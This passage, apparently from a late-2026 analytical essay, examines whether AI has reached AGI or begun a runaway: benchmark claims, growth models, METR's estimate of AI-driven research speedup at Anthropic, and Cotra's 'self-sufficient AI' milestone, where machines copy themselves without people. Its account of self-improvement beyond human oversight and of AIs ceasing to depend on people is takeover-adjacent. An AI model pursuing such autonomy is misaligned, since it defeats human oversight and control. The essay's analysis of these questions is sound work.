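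OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small original video games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Commercial games are much bigger. Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. This has limited relevance to the bet, which requires a system to learn a game within hours, because the improvement came from companies releasing better models over half a year.

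The proofs of 2026 are at least close to Nobel quality in importance, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize. The judges would have to decide whether Alpöge's guidance exceeded the "little" human involvement the bet allows, and whether a proof that nobody yet understands can shift a paradigm. Anthropic also credits Fable 5.2 with solving two open problems in black hole physics. These belong more clearly to science, but they are specialist results.

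A score of 49.1% on changes to existing programs is far from showing that AI can reliably write large new ones without a bug. Six of the ten tasks have no public result strict enough to show whether AI can do them, which isn't evidence that it fails them. A fair count in December is one task probably met and two within reach, so Marcus's figure was reasonable in July and could soon be too low.

The list is also a strange test of whether AI has caught up with people. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults might manage, two as work for experts and four as the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. An AI that managed the six easier tasks would still need two of the hardest four to reach eight. Probably no human could do eight of the ten, and a system could fail most of them and still be better than the average adult at every mental task. Marcus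 presented the tasks in July as things that an AI as good as the best human ought to be able to do, and they are well chosen for that purpose.

### Why Legg and Hassabis still put AGI in the future

People who work on the same kind of system disagree about whether AGI is here. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said AGI was here. DeepMind's two best-known founders disagree, though neither is sceptical of AI.

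On 25 November Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do, which is close to matching the average person at every mental task. So Legg, who helped write the definition of intelligence as success across many environments, thinks current AI still has gaps where ordinary people do not, and that there is about a one in three chance that some of these gaps will remain at the start of 2028.

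Hassabis sets a stricter standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, somewhat sooner than the date he had given at Stanford in May.

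Unlike most benchmarks, this test has an answer that could not appear in the training data, so success would be very hard to dismiss as borrowed from human work. Success would also show that a system can find the right question. The Riemann hypothesis has been available as a precise statement since 1859, but nobody in 1911 had set out the equations of general relativity as a problem to solve. Einstein had to see that gravity and acceleration were connected and then find the mathematics to express it.

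The test is far too hard, though, to show whether AI matches people in general. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it, so a failure would show only that the system could not match Einstein. A system might also fail because it had too little to learn from, since much less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a leading model.

### The objection that there is no single scale

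Riemer and Peter would say that all these comparisons start from a mistake. In their University of Sydney article, they object to the word "surpass" because it suggests that people and machines can be measured on the same scale and that machines are catching up. They write that AI vastly exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. To the question of which is more intelligent, they answer that it "does not compute". Marcus, who shares little else of their theory, also calls intelligence multidimensional. He expects progress on some dimensions and not others, so he doubts that later generations will identify a single moment as the singularity.

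The invented scores support their point. Prodigy's six scores average 64 and All-rounder's average 58, so Prodigy seems more intelligent. But if following a film, learning a job and cooking count twice as much as the other three tasks, Prodigy's average falls to 54 and All-rounder's rises to 66. The scores don't determine which weighting is right. Anyone who says that AI is now "smarter than humans", without further detail, has chosen a weighting, usually without noticing.

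AI could surpass people even if there is no common scale of intelligence, because the two can be compared on a specific task. A forklift lifts more than a weightlifter, and showing this requires no theory of what muscles and hydraulics have in common. Riemer and Peter make such comparisons themselves when they say that AI exceeds humans at some tasks.

Comparisons on single tasks can also support a general one. If a system does at least as well as a person on every task in a list, and better on some, then it does better overall whatever weight each task is given. All-rounder meets this condition when compared with the average adult. Prodigy doesn't, so whether it is more intelligent than a person depends on the weights chosen. Current AI is like Prodigy. Riemer and Peter are therefore right about 2026, but their argument gives no reason to expect the gaps in AI's abilities to last.

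Critics could argue that no list of tasks is ever complete, and that some human abilities, such as comforting a friend out of shared experience, may make sense only for a living person. It would then be impossible to show that AI had surpassed people at everything. This matters less for a singularity, because few of its consequences require AI to surpass people at everything. An employer choosing between an AI agent and an accountant cares about how well each does the accounts. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires only an AI that is better than people at designing machines.

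## Whether AI now drives its own progress

I. J. Good gave no rate for his intelligence explosion. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a self-improving AI could keep getting better forever, but slowly. An AI company might hand all of its research to machines and still see only steady progress. Whether an intelligence explosion has begun therefore depends on how much of the research AI does and whether the resulting gains make further gains come faster.

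### What a runaway requires

The simplest model of this feedback treats capability as a single number, A, whose growth depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the rate at which capability grows. The constant k sets the overall speed, and p measures how strongly growth depends on current capability.

- If p is below 1, capability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
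- If p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth, like money at a fixed rate of interest.
- If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| Year | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
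| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | Infinite |

With p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which grows without limit as t approaches 10 years. The first doubling takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. With p = 1, capability reaches only about 2.7 after ten years.

No machine can have infinite capability, so real growth must leave the curve before year 10. The formula keeps k fixed however large A becomes, as though researchers never ran short of chips, electricity or things to discover. When growth leaves the curve matters a great deal, because an AI that left it at year 9 would have improved tenfold by then, and one that left it at year 9.9 a hundredfold.

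A runaway can also be very slow. With p = 1.1, the formula doesn't reach infinity until year 100, and capability after ten years is 2.9, compared with 2.7 at p = 1. AI researchers' data is too noisy to distinguish the two.

A more basic difficulty is that capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has steps of equal size, as a thermometer does. The choice of measure changes p, so a claim about p means little unless its author names the measure. If A doubles every year, p is 1, but the logarithm of A rises by the same amount each year, so using the logarithm as the measure makes p 0. A test score that can't go above 100% will never explode, whatever the AI is doing.

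### Two earlier dates for infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* called *Doomsday*. They had fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year, and the population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. For this kind of growth, p is almost exactly 2. The three attributed the growth to cooperation, which lets a larger population develop better technology and so grow faster still. The argument for runaway AI has much the same structure.

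Doomsday has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The case is instructive because the formula seemed to work for so long. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, slightly below the actual total of about 5.3 billion. But the growth rate had been falling since the late 1960s, and by 2020 the formula gives 27 billion, when the true figure was under 8 billion. People with better technology had turned out to want fewer children. A larger population still produced more inventions, but these no longer led to further population growth. Two thousand years of data had shown no sign of this change.

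The historian Henry Adams had made a similar forecast half a century earlier. He started from the rate at which coal production doubled, extended his "Law of Acceleration" to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*).

These failures show that the feedback can stop at any link, and that this will be visible in the growth rate decades before it is visible in the total. They don't show that a runaway is impossible, since the human population did grow faster than exponentially for a very long time.

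### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's 2010 paper contains the most careful argument that the feedback will be strong enough. He argued in three stages, each assuming that no disaster, deliberate halt or similar event intervenes.

1. There will be AI at the human level. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.
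2. Soon afterwards there will be AI beyond the human level. People will probably build the first human-level AI by a method that they can extend, such as better programming. (Having children is not extendible in this way, because parents can't get cleverer children by working harder at it.)
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, because each system can use the method better than its designer could.

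The third stage depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this, the gains can shrink with each generation. If the first gain is 10% and each later one is half the one before, the machines will level off at about 21% above the people who started the process. Chalmers also noticed that the argument works for any ability that helps to create systems with more of it, such as skill at AI research.

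The philosopher David Thorstad replied in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the claim of such fast and sustained growth is extraordinary and that its defenders haven't supplied evidence to match. He gave several reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, a single slow step can hold back everything else, and physics limits how far hardware can improve. He also pointed out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as playing chess.

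His evidence on ideas includes a finding by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This sounds fatal to a runaway, but whether it is depends on how much better the researchers get. Suppose that doubling A doubles the amount of research done each year. If the next doubling of A needs three times as much work as the last, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. If it needs only one and a half times as much work, it will take three-quarters as long. In general, when each doubling needs d times as much work as the one before,

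p = 2 − log₂ d

So p is above 1 whenever d is below 2. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period Bloom and colleagues studied, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or only about 15% per doubling. If chips had done the research, and chips twice as dense had done twice as much of it, the growth in research would easily have been enough for a runaway.

Thorstad can answer that doubling computing power doesn't double intelligence, and he offers evidence from chess to support this. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Lewis's problem arises here too. Thorstad has shown that the proportionality thesis is not obvious and that Chalmers gave too little support for it, but not that it is false of AI research, which AI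 had barely begun to be able to do in 2024.

### Longer and longer tasks

The best-known measure of AI's progress in this area comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Its "time horizon" has units that anyone can understand, because it compares AI with the hours that people need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
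2. An AI agent attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed.
4. The time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

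The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

METR's first analysis, which covered models from 2019 to March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. METR also tried fitting a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date, but a plain exponential fitted those years much better. So by this measure p looked like 1 in early 2025. Growth has since become markedly faster, which is consistent with the early stage of a runaway, but also with companies having found a better training method and moved to a new, steeper exponential.

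Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. Those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best in such fields. Companies had not focused this training on the fourth measure, performance without external tools. It showed no acceleration, though the data were too thin to rule one out.

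METR's newest tasks include some that can't be scored automatically, and AI does much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research, so an AI with a 27-hour time horizon on programming tasks may still be poor at research.

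### How much faster AI research has become

According to AI companies' own figures, AI now does most of their programming. Clark said in May that Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, and that when he returned from paternity leave in February, some colleagues no longer wrote any code themselves. METR notes that Anthropic reported each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI.

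More code is some evidence of more progress, but the two don't necessarily grow at the same rate. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, and every result needed both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and get twice as much done, which would take only twice as much code. Eight times as much code can't be explained this way, so either AI's code has replaced some of the other work, or people are writing code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued from standard economic assumptions that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Other METR staff disagree. One reply to him suggested that a team might use AI-written code to try far more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

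METR tried to measure the progress itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main numbers. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

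These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later improvement. The index covers well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can't see the reasons for the 80% figure either.

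Secrecy can also lead outsiders to underestimate the speedup. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document made this claim with less certainty, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company keen to advertise runaway progress would be unlikely to understate the figure, but a company might well understate it to avoid the obligations that come with crossing a threshold.

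#### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on its effective compute, E, the product of the computing power used to train it, C, and a multiplier, M, for how efficiently the algorithms use that power:

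E = M × C

When two quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates roughly add (their logarithmic growth rates add exactly). Suppose that M and C each used to contribute one unit of growth, for a total of two. If C still contributes one, M must contribute three for the total to reach four, so the algorithms must improve three times as fast as before.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and chips to run experiments on. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so if the number of chips stays the same, output grows with the square root of labour. Tripling output then takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to roughly ten times the labour, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff estimate their speedup at about twelvefold. People are bad at estimating how much a tool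 helps them, so the agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it looks.

Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from having ten times the staff, who would get in one another's way.

### What people still do

Cotra's calculation fits well with what people inside the companies describe. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Clark describes an experiment in which one person ran a team of nine research agents, setting some of the initial directions while the agents did the investigating. He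 says people elsewhere at Anthropic are moving into a "verification layer" that checks what AI produces, and that they often slow the systems down.

In the earlier example of how human steps slow a project, people kept a tenth of the work, AI did the rest 100 times faster, and the whole project went about nine times faster. On Cotra's assumptions, nine times the labour gives three times the progress in algorithms and twice the progress overall. So a company where people still do a tenth of the research would speed up by about as much as METR estimated. Even infinitely fast AI would barely increase overall progress further while people kept that tenth. If they handed half of their share to AI, and it did that part 100 times faster too, overall progress would be about two and a half times as fast as before AI.

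Making AI faster at what it already does will now achieve little. Further progress depends on whether it can take over the tasks that people have kept, which mostly require judgement, such as choosing a direction or telling a real result from a spurious one. METR's staff found AI's proposals for new tests useless, which suggests that this last tenth of the work will be harder to hand over than the rest. But Clark's colleagues handed over their coding within months once a model was just good enough, and people do some of the checking only because they don't yet trust the results.

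Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of the year. If that extrapolation is right, people were still leading the research in November 2026.

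### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Software alone can drive runaway progress only if better algorithms contribute enough to AI's capabilities. AI can supply more research labour almost at once, because a company can run another copy of a model, but it can't produce more chips that quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable yet, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had generally guessed too high.

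Outside estimates have tended to attribute more of the progress to chips. *Transformative AI*, a lecture the economist Anton Korinek gave at the Bank of England in June 2026, put the growth in computing power for training leading models at more than fourfold a year and the growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2.5-fold. On those numbers, chips account for about 60% of the combined growth. Kaplan has seen the private data and is probably right about his own company. If he is, AI researchers can speed up the larger part of progress, which makes a runaway more likely.

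People did most of the research in the years Kaplan describes, so the better algorithms were not necessarily AI's work. He also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because nobody knows whether an idea works until they have tested it. He writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which treats it as something still to be prevented.

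Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate AI research, broke the feedback into three links and asked what METR's assessment implied about each. He assumed for this purpose that the supply of chips stays fixed. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, the links are as follows:

- **More capable AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour.
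- **More labour produces more research overall.** This could fail if experiments have to queue for chips. Some economists expected that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without extra chips, and a doubling of progress, with no faster growth in computing power, counts strongly against them. A shortage could still start to hurt later. Some algorithms may also show their worth only in larger models than anyone can yet afford to train.
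- **More research produces more capable AI.** This is where Thorstad's diminishing returns come in. Davidson became only slightly more confident here, since some recent progress came from ideas, such as reinforcement learning, that happened to pay off well.

Von Foerster's population formula failed at a link of this sort, so it makes sense to examine each link separately. Davidson concluded that AI would probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". Even without runaway acceleration, he said, full automation would make progress two or three times faster, and he doubted that the world could cope with that.

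Others drew bolder conclusions from the same report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times faster, after removing from METR's estimate the fifth of the acceleration that has other causes. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They now all think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They admirably say how wrong they had been, but that error is a reason for caution about the new forecast, which extends trends about a year old. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but the details of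 that analysis are redacted.

### The wider economy

Runaway AI progress that mattered to most people would eventually show up in the economy outside the AI companies. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) described two ways ever cheaper computing could make the whole economy accelerate. Consumers might shift their spending towards products that depend on computing, so that the fastest-improving industries became most of the economy. Or businesses might find it easy to replace workers with machines. The supply of workers grows slowly, but machines can make more machines, so an economy that no longer needed workers could grow much faster.

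Each route should show up in ordinary statistics. Productivity growth should accelerate, information products should take up a growing share of people's spending, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers should rise towards 100%. Computers and software should also make up a growing share of business capital. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. People spend much of their extra income on things like health care, where productivity rises slowly, and this lowers average productivity growth. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in business capital were both rising as predicted, but so slowly that the economy would not reach a singularity for many decades.

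Both trends have since become stronger. Workers' share of US business output fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, only about 4% of the US economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. But US output per hour grew by only roughly 2 to 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the Internet boom around 2000. Building a data centre also counts as growth even if its computers are never put to good use.

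These figures predate the advances of 2026. They would be early signs of a take-off at most, judging by the order in which Korinek expects the symptoms to appear. Korinek expects money, chips and talent to pour into AI first, and its abilities to improve quickly. Rapid progress in other sciences, a fall in the value of mental work and fast economic growth would come later. On this view, normal economic growth in 2026 is not evidence against runaway AI progress inside the laboratories.

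Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that the later symptoms would follow so readily. They accept that AI will keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to decide who is liable when it is wrong, retrain its staff and persuade its regulator. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is consistent with what METR found.

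This argument is strong for hospitals but much weaker for AI companies. A laboratory that wants to use AI for its own research needs nobody's permission and employs the people best able to adapt, and by Clark's account Anthropic reorganised its work within a few months. Institutions could therefore delay the effects on ordinary life while AI research speeds up inside the laboratories. This separation can't last indefinitely, because laboratories depend on the slower world outside for customers, investors and electricity. But if Kapoor and his co-authors are right, an intelligence explosion could be well under way before its effects appear in the economy, and a singularity that changes human affairs beyond recognition would come years after one in Chalmers's core sense.

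### Findings that would show a runaway

The evidence so far fits p being above 1, but it doesn't yet distinguish this from a single jump to a faster exponential. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one large step, when Anthropic released its Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule out this reading, but they cover a short period and outsiders can't examine them.

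Another year of the same measurements would help answer the question. By METR's estimate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, between October 2025 and October 2026. If it makes four years' worth in the next twelve months, with computing power and staff growing no faster than before, then each doubling is taking less time and p is above 1 for that measure. If it makes two years' worth again, AI has sped up progress without setting off a runaway. Even holding that pace would require AI's contribution to keep growing, since the easy ideas will already have been used.

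A company could also test the feedback directly by giving successive generations of AI models the same number of chips for research and measuring how long each takes to double training efficiency. If the times kept falling, better AI would be more than making up for harder problems. If they rose, Thorstad would be right about the part of the process that matters most. A narrowing gap on METR's judgement tasks would also be evidence for a runaway, because those tasks resemble the work that people still do. A rise in the figure of 1.4 for all developers would be further evidence, because it would show that the acceleration isn't limited to one company or its benchmarks.

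Most of the data for these tests already exist, but the companies hold them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now published how their models' pretraining loss has changed over the years. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and it is one of the few measures that stay comparable across model generations. As Kaplan notes, it leaves out the gains from later reinforcement learning, which seem to account for much of the recent acceleration.

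## Whether AI could keep running without people

Even if AI took over all the research at the companies that build it, people would still run the mines, chip factories and power stations that it relies on. In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as the milestone at which this dependence would end. AIs would reach it when they had all the chips, factories, power plants and robots they needed, so that they "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" without people. Cotra thought that "AGI" had become too vague to be worth arguing about, and she wanted a milestone that would be harder to weaken.

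### What the machines would have to do

The AIs would first have to stay switched on. Cotra compares this to a living body constantly repairing itself. Pumps, transformers and turbines wear out, so robots would have to find each fault, fetch the right part and fit it.

Making more copies would be easy at first. The AIs could compress themselves into smaller models or write more efficient code, and so fit more copies onto the chips they already had. When these savings ran out, they would need more hardware, and would have to run a long industrial chain:

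1. Mine very pure quartz, which comes from specialised mines.
2. Use it to manufacture wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which chips are made.
3. Etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which project the patterns with light.
4. Put up buildings to house the chips.
5. Build new power sources to run them.

This list leaves out most of the work. Cotra told the 80,000 Hours podcast that chip factories contain machines that were built by other machines, in a chain that goes back to raw materials. To keep growing, the AIs would also have to replace materials that ran short and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. They might have to prepare for geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the Sun and can damage power grids. Cotra thinks all this would eventually require science far beyond what people know.

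Some of these tasks are much more urgent than others. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would probably start to fail within days, because nobody would deliver fuel or repair faults. Data centres would stop when their backup generators ran out of diesel. The chips would last for years if the power stayed on, and most of the new science could wait for decades. An AI that was very good at designing chips could therefore still lose power in the first week if it had no robots to repair equipment such as pumps.

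The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose an AI could run a power station, but people still do the job. If everyone died, the AI might not have time to build and install enough robots to take over before the grid failed. By Cotra's definition this AI isn't self-sufficient, while an equally able one with robots already in place might be. She considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a delay of twenty years has a real disagreement with her about the economy, even if they agree about what AI will be able to do.

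### Two forecasts decades apart

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, presents very different forecasts from Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January essay she said it might come within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen. His figures imply at least a 40% chance that it will arrive between twenty and fifty years from now, so he mainly doubts that it will happen soon, not that it can happen.

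Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. She thinks such systems could use human labour to build robots for themselves. Within perhaps a year or two, AI and robots might be running the chip factories, doing the repairs and gathering the raw materials without needing people.

Lee relies mainly on his experience of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's wheeled delivery robots carried lunch to people at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects a combination of maintenance costs and thin profits. He draws a similar lesson from driverless taxis.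 Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

These cases are good evidence that a working robot can spread slowly when it doesn't save much money. They are weaker evidence about robots that help make AI chips, because AI companies would pay a great deal for another chip factory.

### Whether robots need better hands or better brains

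Factories already produce tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but few are very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is that they have bad brains, as was the case for driverless cars. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. He says picking something up without crushing it is hard for a robot, while dancing is fairly easy.

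Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, mentioned Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors good enough to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. One answer is that robots could use other sensors instead. Driverless cars, for example, supplement their cameras with radar and lasers.

Better evidence for Cotra's view comes from what people can do with crude substitutes for hands. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Since the late 1940s, operators have also used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material. In both cases a human brain makes up for poor hardware, which suggests that a better artificial brain could make today's robots much more capable. But many of these amputees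 had one healthy hand, and all of them lived among people with two, who could take on the awkward jobs. The AIs in Cotra's scenario would have no people to help them.

Lee himself said that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, if necessary by operating machines redesigned with bigger knobs. Binder expects engineers to mount tools directly on robot arms. Which forecast is right therefore seems likely to depend more on robots' durability than on their hands.

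### Repair

Lee imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who earns $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Its work would be worth about $5,000 per 168-hour week. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. At Binder's rate, that robot would still make money if each repair cost a few hundred dollars, but it would lose money if each repair cost $6,000.

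If everyone were dead, money wouldn't matter, but the robots would have to repair one another at least as fast as they broke down. Suppose each robot works for 168 hours between breakdowns. If a repair takes eight hours of robot labour, including making the spare part, upkeep uses about 5% of the robots' working time, and they can spend the rest running mines and power stations. If a repair takes 168 hours, they can do nothing except repair one another. If it takes any longer, the number of working robots falls until none are left.

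It is unclear where real humanoids stand on this scale, because manufacturers advertise how many robots they ship but seldom how long the robots last. AgiBot, the Chinese company that ships the most, seems to agree with Lee that durability is a separate problem. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), the company calls building a prototype, designing a robot for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance "entirely separate challenges". Li (2026) likewise writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

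### How many robots there are and what they do

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing very quickly. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that the firm counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 for the whole year, about three times its total for 2025. At that rate, shipments double roughly every seven months.

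The exact numbers are uncertain. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites an estimate of just over 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, somewhat below Counterpoint's total. The gap is much wider for 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report whose figure for China alone is nearly twice Counterpoint's for the world. The industry report and Counterpoint may be counting different kinds of machine.

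Most of these robots do nothing that would keep an AI running. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing data to train other robots. About 19% were for services such as guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues.

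The share of robots doing industrial work is rising slowly, if at all. IDC (2026), another research firm, reported in April that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. Counterpoint's closest figure is about 80%, though the firms' categories may not match exactly. Still, if Cotra is right that robots mainly lack good brains, the robots that collect training data may matter more than their lack of useful work suggests.

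### How fast production could grow

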